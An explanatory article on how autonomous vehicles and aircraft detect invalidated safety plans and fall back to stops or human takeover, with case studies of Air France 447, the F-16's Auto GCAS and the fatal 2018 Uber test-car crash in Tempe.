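# When an autonomous system's safety plan fails without warning: monitors, emergency stops and handing control to a human

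## How a safety plan becomes invalid and what can replace it

A human-centred autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions while people ride in it, work beside it or supervise it. Self-driving cars, hospital delivery robots and aircraft on autopilot are examples. The machine follows a safety plan, which consists of an intended course of action and the assumptions under which it is safe, such as that the road ahead is clear, the brakes work and the speed reading is right. If an event makes one of these assumptions false while the machine is carrying out the plan, the plan becomes invalid. The machine or a person then has to replace it, often within seconds.

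Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, describe a delivery vehicle in a plant yard that meets a large unknown object on its narrow route. The vehicle's plan assumed that the route to the delivery point would be clear. A safety monitor, which checks during operation whether the system and its surroundings still meet the safety conditions, has to detect the change. What the vehicle then does instead is its fallback. It might compare a camera image with pictures on the internet, prod the object to see if it is just an empty box, push it aside, drive round it or call for help. It can also stop, which in a quiet yard does little more than delay a parcel. On a motorway, most of these options are unavailable and stopping is itself dangerous.

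### Invalidation as a change of mode

A survey of research on self-driving cars, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, treats this kind of event as a switch from one discrete mode to another. The mode has the symbol σ. The vehicle's state (its position, speed and heading) is x, the command to steering and brakes is u, the sensor measurement is y, and k counts time steps:

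x(k+1) = f_σ(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = h_σ(x(k))

x(k) must lie in X_safe,σ

Here f describes how the vehicle moves, h what it can observe, and X_safe the set of states that count as safe. All three depend on σ, so an event can invalidate a plan by changing any of them. A tyre blowout changes f, so the same steering command produces a different path. A sensor fault changes h, so the car's measurements no longer show where it is, even though it may move exactly as before. A parked lorry that blocks the view of a crossing leaves the car's motion unchanged but shrinks X_safe, because a pedestrian may be standing behind the lorry, and a speed that was acceptable with a clear view no longer is.

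The switch is instantaneous, and a state inside the safe region of one mode can lie outside the safe region of the next, so a car can go from safe to unsafe without moving. Small sensor noise is different because it doesn't change the mode, and an ordinary controller can handle it. The machine also has to infer σ from its measurements. If it infers wrongly, it keeps applying rules for a situation that no longer exists.

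### Foreseen and unforeseen events

Zheng and colleagues consider only "known unknowns", which are events that designers can foresee without knowing when they will happen or how likely they are. For example, a sensor may fail or another driver may cut in. An engineer can define the mode for such an event beforehand and prepare a fallback for it.

Other events have no σ because nobody thought of them. Marron and colleagues give five reasons why such gaps will always remain. People invent new objects after the machine has left the factory. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money, and customers use machines in places the developers never considered. Ordinary events combine in more ways than any test programme can cover. Attackers look for what the developers overlooked. The paper proposes building in broad rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down".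 Such a rule can work for events nobody has named, provided the monitor can at least detect that the situation is unfamiliar. That is a demanding condition, because if neither the planner nor the safety monitor has a model of an icy road, both will keep operating as if the tyres had their expected grip.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to break off its journey with a minimal-risk manoeuvre. This manoeuvre brings an automated vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, a stable stopped state, when it cannot continue. They do not claim the list is complete. To help sort it, they use the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work.

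| Where the reason arises | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Failure inside the operational design domain | 17 | Collision, hardware or software fault, power failure, loss of radio link, flash ice, fog banks, objects on the road, occupants interfering by force |
| Limit of the operational design domain | 4 | Car leaves the domain and no driver takes over; sensors give no reliable information; wrong road markings |
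| Unexpected, or not considered in the design | 6 | Conditions that changed without a software update; combinations of events that designers thought too improbable |

Only three of the 27 entries are faults in the car's own hardware, software or power supply, while nine concern weather, the road surface or other traffic. More reliable components would therefore leave most of the listed problems unsolved. One of the nine is only partly unforeseen, because the designers considered the hazard but assumed it would be less severe. For example, more rain might fall than they planned for.

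### The time budget

A fallback helps only if it begins soon enough. The time budget is the time between the event that breaks the plan and the last moment at which harm can still be avoided, and it sets a simple condition:

detection time + decision time + response time < time left before harm becomes unavoidable

The right-hand side depends on what Zheng and colleagues call the inevitable failure set, the states from which every available command leads to failure. A car can be in this set while still well short of the obstacle. If the problem is detected only after the car enters the set, no fallback can prevent the failure.

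A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, that leaves 25 metres, or 1.25 seconds, for the monitor to detect the obstacle, the system to choose to brake and the brakes to begin to act. On a slippery road that allows only 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 40 metres and the available time falls to half a second. An event that reduces grip therefore both invalidates the plan and shortens the time for replacing it. Slowing down before a blocked view gives the system more time. At 15 metres per second on the dry road, it would have about 2.4 seconds.

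Engineers can try to shrink the left-hand side with a more sensitive monitor, but this causes more false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there endangers the driver behind. Detection is also harder than many published methods assume. A camera whose calibration drifts over weeks does not give the clear signal that a camera going dark does, and a monitor near its threshold may switch repeatedly between modes.

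### Four responses and what each presupposes

The mildest response is to correct the command and carry on. A filter sits between the planner and the actuators and picks the permitted command closest to the one the planner wanted. In a common version, a function B measures the safety margin, positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the filter accepts only commands for which

B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(present state)

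where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, the vehicle may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. Zheng and colleagues cite an automated e-scooter whose filter caps its speed when a sudden obstacle shortens the distance available for braking. The method presupposes that the machine has identified the mode correctly, that its model of its own motion still holds, and that at least one safe command exists. A badly constructed B can leave the filter with no permitted command at all, and an aggressive cut-in is the sort of moment when that happens.

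A system can instead abandon the planner's command and run a prepared manoeuvre once the margin falls below a threshold. One design in the survey steers by motion sensors alone after its cameras fail. This approach works only if someone has prepared a manoeuvre for the failure that occurred and the vehicle still has the steering, braking and sensing needed to perform it. Some planners extend the idea by preparing several branches in advance for different possible futures.

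Stopping is a fail-safe mode, a fallback that ends the task to limit harm. Switching the autonomy off is another. Mathematically, the goal changes from staying inside the safe set indefinitely to reaching a stopped state in a finite number of steps without leaving the safe set on the way. Braking may not meet that last requirement. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its radio link on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback could count as unsafe.

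To make a better stop, such as on the hard shoulder, a car must be fail-operational, meaning it can keep controlling itself safely after a fault, at least until it can stop. This requires backup systems, so Mercedes-Benz gave its Drive Pilot system duplicate braking and steering. Duplicates add cost and weight, and the logic that switches between them can also fail.

The remaining response is to hand control to a person, usually through a takeover request, which signals that person to resume control. This works only if the person is awake, within reach of working controls and able to understand the situation in the time available. The person may also be remote. A remote assistant responds to a vehicle's queries or proposes a path, usually without steering it, while a remote driver operates the steering and brakes over a radio link. Kröger and Brettin doubt that a remote person can reliably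 make up for the system's shortcomings. The operator goes suddenly from having little to do to a heavy workload, with incomplete data and perhaps several vehicles to look after. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

Relying on a remote operator also has a structural weakness. Brettin and colleagues consider an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the link degrades halfway, the operator cannot control the car, and the automation is somewhere it was not designed to drive. Unless the designers have provided a separate means of stopping, neither the operator nor the automation can carry out a proper fallback.

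### Who must act: SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sets out the usual scale for describing this division of duties, from 0 to 5. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in who must act when the system cannot.

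| Level | While the feature is on | When the system cannot continue | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver takes over all driving immediately | Some cars brake to a stop; the level does not require it |
| 3 | System does all the driving within its domain; a person stays ready to take over | System issues a takeover request; person drives on or brings the car to a stop | The vehicle may stop in its own path |
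| 4 | System does all the driving within its domain | System itself reaches a minimal-risk condition | No response is necessary |

The levels of driving automation differ in who must detect a problem, decide what to do and respond in the time available. At Level 2 the driver must do all three, sometimes without warning. A Level 3 system is supposed to detect its own limits and keep driving for "at least several seconds" after requesting a takeover, but the decision and response fall to a person who may have been doing something else. A Level 4 system must do all three itself. It may also delay switching off when a passenger asks, whereas Level 2 and Level 3 features disengage immediately on request.

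The SAE levels describe how a design assigns duties, but they don't show that anyone can fulfil them. Under SAE's scheme, a driver who stops watching the road while using a Level 2 feature still has the driver's duties. Experiments are needed to show whether a person can perform those duties after half an hour of inattention.

### Minimal risk is not the same as safety

SAE International defines the minimal-risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition covers both a car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on and a car stopped in a live traffic lane.

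An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects to this breadth and distinguishes the condition a system can achieve from the one it should be expected to achieve. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, and a stop in the lane is the best anyone could expect. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do. But the rest of the car still works and the shoulder is there, so the essay counts this as a failure of the driving system, even if the system made the right choice with what it had left.

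Without this distinction, according to the essay, the Level 4 requirement becomes meaningless. If the minimal-risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, then every system that manages to stop meets it, and a crude Level 3 feature that can only stop in its lane would qualify as Level 4. The boundary between the driving system and the rest of the car is hard to draw, as the essay concedes, since a brake actuator could belong to either. But the central point still holds, because a bad stop is still bad even if the machine could do no better.

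Brettin and colleagues adopt a taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues that defines a safe state as one that poses no unreasonable risk. A minimal-risk condition may still pose unreasonable risk, since "minimal" compares it only with the other options available at the time. The taxonomy calls a system fail-safe only if it remains in a safe state after a fault. Engineers often call a mode "fail-safe" because of its purpose, whether or not it achieves that purpose.

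The risk of stopping depends heavily on where the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin rate a stop in a motorway lane as more dangerous than one in a town because the speed difference between the stationary car and the traffic is larger. They regard the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway. Even there, a change in traffic can make a tolerable position worse, so the vehicle or its operator has to find a way to leave.

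Regulators have begun to use a more modest term, "mitigated" risk condition, which appeared in drafts of the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules in June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). An SAE submission in April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), noted that the draft neither defined an unsafe stopping place nor required a report when a vehicle reached this condition in one. A vehicle could therefore stop somewhere dangerous and still count as having achieved its fallback.

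Kröger and Brettin take a stricter view. They argue that if the only stop available on a stretch of road would be unacceptably risky, that stretch should probably lie outside the car's operational design domain, even if the car can drive it well when nothing goes wrong.

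## Air France 447: an autopilot that switched itself off, and a system built the other way round

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its engines and flight controls were working. A loss of reliable speed readings, which lasted 29 seconds on the left side of the cockpit, broke the safety plan. The main account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, which used flight recorders that a search team raised from the sea floor two years after the crash.

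### How ice invalidated the plan

An airliner calculates its speed from the difference between two pressures. A Pitot probe, a small tube that faces forward, measures the total pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air alone. The A330 has three Pitot probes, each with its own processing channel and heaters to keep it free of ice. But in a dense cloud of ice crystals at high altitude, crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and the indicated speed drops with it, although the aircraft hasn't slowed down. In a worked example from BEA, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97, and its altimeter would read about 300 feet too low. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

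The flight control computers guard against a bad probe by comparing the speeds from all three. They normally use the middle value. If one speed moves too far from the other two, they discard it and average the others. If those two also disagree, they discard both. This comparison is weaker when two probes ice up together, because the middle value is then wrong. A second check therefore treats a fall of more than 30 knots in one second as a fault.

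Just after 02:10 UTC, two of the three speed readings dropped within about a second of each other. The autopilot, which needs at least two valid sets of air data, disconnected at 02:10:05, and the automatic thrust control disconnected seconds later. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the rule the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

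The ice changed what the aircraft could measure (h in the notation introduced earlier) but not how it moved (f). The change of control law then altered f as well. The aircraft now rolled differently in response to the same stick movement, and the pilots had to learn this while flying.

### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had 807 hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. The co-pilot monitoring him had 4,479 hours on the two types.

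| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects; aircraft starts rolling right; pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 5 s | Stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | Monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | Left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 s | Stall warning starts to sound continuously; pilot flying applies full thrust and goes on pulling |
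| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 1 min 37 s | Captain returns; aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | Impact |

Within ten seconds of taking over, the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft went on to climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute. No airliner's engines can sustain such a climb at 35,000 feet, so the aircraft paid for the height with speed. If thrust only balances drag, the exchange is

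v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds through the air before and after, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height gained. BEA's worked example gives a true airspeed of 461 knots for an A330 in similar cruise (true airspeed is higher than the indicated figure at altitude). A climb of 3,000 feet, about what flight 447 gained, would reduce that to 380 knots. In fact the aircraft lost more, because the engines were producing less thrust than level flight required and drag increased as the nose came up.

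As an aircraft slows, its wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack, to keep producing enough lift. Beyond a certain angle, the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. Pushing the nose down corrects this, but the pilot flying mostly pulled it up, and by the time the captain returned, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

BEA simulated the first 50 seconds with nobody touching the stick. The aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and height would barely have changed. The crew's best response was to make small corrections in roll and almost none in pitch.

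The speed readings were wrong for about half a minute on the left and may have been wrong for most of a minute on the right, partly because the monitoring pilot switched that display to the third probe just as the second was recovering. More than three minutes of flight remained once all three readings agreed, but the crew had somewhat under two minutes from the disconnection to save the aircraft, and easy corrections were possible only in the first minute. The aircraft left its safe range of speed and height within that minute, and BEA considers that by about 02:12 only an extremely purposeful crew who understood what was happening might have recovered it.

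### Why disconnecting was a reasonable design

An autopilot that acts on a false speed can do harm quickly. If the automatic thrust control acted on a false reading of 97 knots, it would add power to an aircraft already at cruising speed. BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. In two of them, the automatic thrust control stayed on, and the engines' fan speed swung between 48 and 100 per cent of its reference value.

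It also would not have been safe for the computers to wait until two readings agreed and then carry on. In two other cases, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings matched, but both were wrong. Agreement between sensors is good evidence only if they fail independently, and probes passing through the same cloud don't fail independently.

The safety monitor worked. It detected within a second or so that one of the plan's assumptions no longer held, and it stopped the automation from acting on bad data. The weakness was in the fallback, which relied on two pilots taking over in the dark, in turbulence, with no notice. Air France, Airbus and the aviation authorities all knew that probes iced up. According to the BEA, they considered the risk mitigated because a written procedure existed and earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths. They had not checked whether crews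 used the procedure.

### What the handover demanded

The crew first had to work out what had happened. The flight control computers had detected a pattern typical of several iced probes, but the pilots received no message about this. The cockpit screen showed a quickly changing list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The list included a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

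The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic aids, then set a pitch of about 5 degrees and a prescribed thrust. Both co-pilots had practised it in a simulator during the previous six months, but the exercise was at low altitude and without the messages that filled the screen on flight 447. BEA thinks these differences help explain why neither pilot connected the symptoms with the procedure.

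They also had to fly by hand at high altitude, which airline pilots of the time almost never did. At cruising speed, the A330's stall warning sounds at an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees above the normal one. Both men had practised approaches to a stall, but at around 10,000 feet, where the margin is wider, and they knew the warning was coming.

The change to alternate law had meanwhile removed a protection the pilots were used to. In normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, so an A330 can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The pilots also lacked a warning through the stick. On an older aircraft a pilot usually has to pull harder and harder to approach a stall, but an A330 in alternate law can slow into one with the stick at rest. A pilot who hadn't noticed the change of law, or hadn't understood what it meant, could easily conclude that the stall warning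 was false.

The flight director made this worse by remaining partly active. It is a pair of bars on the main display that shows the pilot which way to steer. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and came back automatically when two readings matched, whereas the autopilot would re-engage only if a pilot pressed a button. When the bars came back, the flight director had changed mode and was at times directing a climb. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed the bars, although nothing he said confirms it.

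The other was the stall warning. To prevent false alarms at low airspeed, its logic treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell that low, so the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. By then the crew probably could not have recovered, but the pattern of warnings encouraged the wrong action. The warning had also stopped just as the captain came into the cockpit to make sense of the situation.

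### Startle and the crews who kept control

The BEA attributes the pilot's first hard pull on the stick to startle and emotional shock at the autopilot's sudden disconnection, along with a lack of practice at high altitude. It considers surprise a normal reaction for any crew. Startle explains less well why he kept making nose-up inputs long after the first shock, and the investigators could only list possible reasons. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, acting half-consciously on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, or too overloaded to notice the pitch.

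In the thirteen earlier cases, crews faced much the same problem and mostly kept the aircraft level or descended, and waited. The autopilot disconnected by itself in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Four crews did not recognise that their airspeed was unreliable, and the investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen had carried out the procedure. Yet all the aircraft stayed within their safe range, and apart from some deliberate descents their height varied by about 1,000 feet. One crew was without reliable airspeed readings for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than the crew of flight 447.

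Crews could therefore survive a disconnection like this one, and usually did. The sample can't show how often, because BEA chose cases for which it could get recordings and crew reports. An A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to disaster in 2003. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and for four minutes they alternated between strong nose-up and nose-down inputs. The forces on board ranged from nearly twice normal gravity to slightly negative. The crew pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet.

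Startle is also hard to train for, because a pilot in a simulator knows that something is about to fail and often knows what. BEA concludes that the crew's training gave them no chance to learn how startle would affect their behaviour or teamwork. A good performance in a scheduled exercise is therefore weak evidence of how someone will cope with the same failure when it happens unexpectedly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

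The British psychologist Bainbridge had described much of this 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave them the tasks they don't know how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. As the automation improves, operators practise less often and the situations they have to handle become harder.

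Bainbridge identified several things that a person loses by only watching, including manual skill. Experienced plant operators change a setting with a few well-judged actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and send the process swinging around its target. A once-skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner, and has to take over when the process is already going wrong and demands more skill than usual. The pilot of flight 447 moved his stick almost from stop to stop and kept the aircraft rocking from side to side. This closely resembles the overshoot Bainbridge described, but BEA attributes the rocking to surprise and the unfamiliar control law, so lost skill can be at most part of the explanation.

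People who monitor a process also lose their sense of what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up a picture of the process. Someone who has to take over without warning must act on minimal information. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, and Flight 447 had been on autopilot for more than three and a half hours.

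Her remedies depend on the time available. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. She thought only an automatic response could handle failures that unfold within a few seconds, and that a system shouldn't be built if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She put aircraft in a slower class, where a person can "buy time" with responses practised until they need no thought. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was meant to be such a response. She said this approach required frequent practice on a realistic simulator and an understanding of failures good enough to cover every category, but flight 447's crew had the benefit of neither. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training people, which she called perhaps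 the final irony.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and it gives no estimate of how often takeovers fail. The thirteen crews also complicate her argument, because they coped without following the written procedure, even though they had the same kind of automation as the crew of Flight 447 and presumably little more practice at flying by hand in cruise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her argument to the specialists who study human performance. They treat variation in how people act as a fault and usually try to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation, although few of these remedies would work without it. The thirteen cases partly support this, since the crews' own judgement made up for a gap in the procedure. The crew of Flight 447 also acted on their own judgement, but it was wrong and the aircraft crashed.

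### The F-16: software that takes control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter reverses this arrangement. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the software takes over only if it is about to hit the ground, flying a recovery and then returning control to the pilot.

Automatic ground collision avoidance exists because fighter pilots often crash working aircraft. A pilot can pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the head, and may also lose track of which way is up or fixate on a target. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the system's developer, the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into the ground and states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent figure is the developer's claim about what the software can do, and a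 record of crashes avoided cannot confirm it.

The software repeatedly projects the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery manoeuvre would only just clear the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. Defence Blog reports that the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override it.

Its designers put their requirements in a fixed order: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and then avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision comes last because fighter pilots fly low and fast deliberately, and software that pulled up whenever the ground looked close would spoil their missions and might cause other accidents. Pilots would then want it switched off, and it could not save anyone. Under this order, the software acts as late as possible, when an alert pilot would already have acted. This avoids the trade-off between sensitivity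 and false alarms that most safety monitors face. It is possible only because the recovery is short and predictable enough for the software to calculate the latest moment at which it would still work.

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months, and that two others died in the last two months of that year when they became disoriented and hit the sea or the ground. In later cases the pilot was unable to respond. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada within six months of each other. In the first case the software took over at about 2,600 feet. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who also blacked out and survived.

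The Air Force Research Laboratory officially credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in *Auto GCAS*. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, a different fighter. The Air Force is still extending the F-16 version, according to Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). These numbers are small, but it is hard to see how the unconscious pilots would have survived without the system. The counts don't include the times the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash.

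### How far the comparison goes

On flight 447, the automation did the ordinary flying and left the emergency to the crew. Auto GCAS reverses these roles. The pilot does the ordinary flying, and so stays in practice, while the system handles a brief emergency that it can calculate better than a person can. This avoids the problem Bainbridge described because the pilot doesn't have to do anything during the emergency.

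The F-16 system has advantages that the A330 lacked, though. It deals with a single hazard, for which one manoeuvre nearly always works. It has a good map of the terrain, and its sensors are normally sound when it acts, because the pilot is usually what has failed. Flight 447's computers had lost the airspeed measurement on which much of their control depended, and pulling up, which saves an F-16, stalled the A330. An airliner also faces many failures, from engine fires to jammed controls, that call for different and sometimes opposite responses. We therefore can't conclude from the F-16's record that software should take over from pilots in general.

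Software could in principle have held the prescribed pitch and thrust for a minute or two after the airspeed readings failed, because pitch is measured by inertial sensors, which ice in the probes does not affect. It could have alerted the crew that the speeds were unreliable and let them take over once they understood the problem. The A330 would then have been fail-operational for the loss of airspeed readings, if only briefly. BEA did not test such a mode, and its simulation covered less than a minute of one flight in turbulence that soon eased. The mode would also need different pitch and thrust settings near the ground, where there is much less height to lose if they are wrong.

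## The Uber test car in Tempe: a plan that kept being discarded

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but the car never braked hard. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

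Uber was aiming for SAE Level 4, but during development the operator had to watch the road and take over without being asked, much like a driver using a Level 2 feature.

### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (20 metres per second), just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted where the object would go.

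| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | None yet | None yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; car does not respond |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No response |
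| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| About 1 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
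| 0.02 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How the software lost track of her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still project a pedestrian's path from their speed if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough, but it never gave Herzberg that label.

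Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it relabeled Herzberg a "vehicle" with no history and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, she had kept that label long enough to have some history, and the software predicted a vehicle driving along the lane beside the car. Then the label changed again, and the software discarded that history too. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path, so the software did not slow the car for her.

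A continuous record of her positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, but keeping one might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a little history and still predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal attached to the label. The NTSB also faults the design because it did not give pedestrians the possible goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Such crossings were one of the "known unknowns" that designers can prepare for. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber's own training covered it.

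At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, into the gap the car was about to use, and three-tenths of a second later the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

### One second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. A second limit, 5 metres per second cubed, applied to how quickly the braking could build up. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

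Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Its concern was reasonable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not report how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

The car's response after the delay is harder to defend. If the permitted braking could now prevent the collision, the car would brake up to its limit. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the crash. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. Waiting a second made it worse unless the hazard had moved away or had never existed, so the car was likely to respond most weakly when the danger was real.

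The delay used up 1.0 of the 1.2 seconds that remained. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. Removing the delay without changing these limits would have helped only a little. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking with 1.2 seconds left would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph.

### What the design expected of the operator

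Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and intervene to prevent a collision. Operators also had to record unusual events on a tablet. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency and was expected to step in only if an imminent collision was real and not a software error.

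The system gave her very little help with this. It was designed to alert her before the car left the mapped area, and when a sensor failed and the system switched itself off, but it gave no alert when it began to withhold braking. The only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging.

Phone records show that the operator's account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. A camera in the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data contradict this.

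The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. That was a real engineering problem, but switching off Volvo's system left the car without an independent safety monitor, and Uber's replacement braked less hard than Volvo's.

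### Where the time went

To apply the time-budget inequality to the crash, we need to know the last useful moment for braking, which depends on the car's stopping distance. Police tests found that the car could slow at 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared). From 44 mph, it would stop in roughly 21 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. The brakes also need a moment to build up force.

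Volvo's simulations suggest a similar limit. Volvo modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its standard system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because it arrived later and she had time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, and it had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a track test with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

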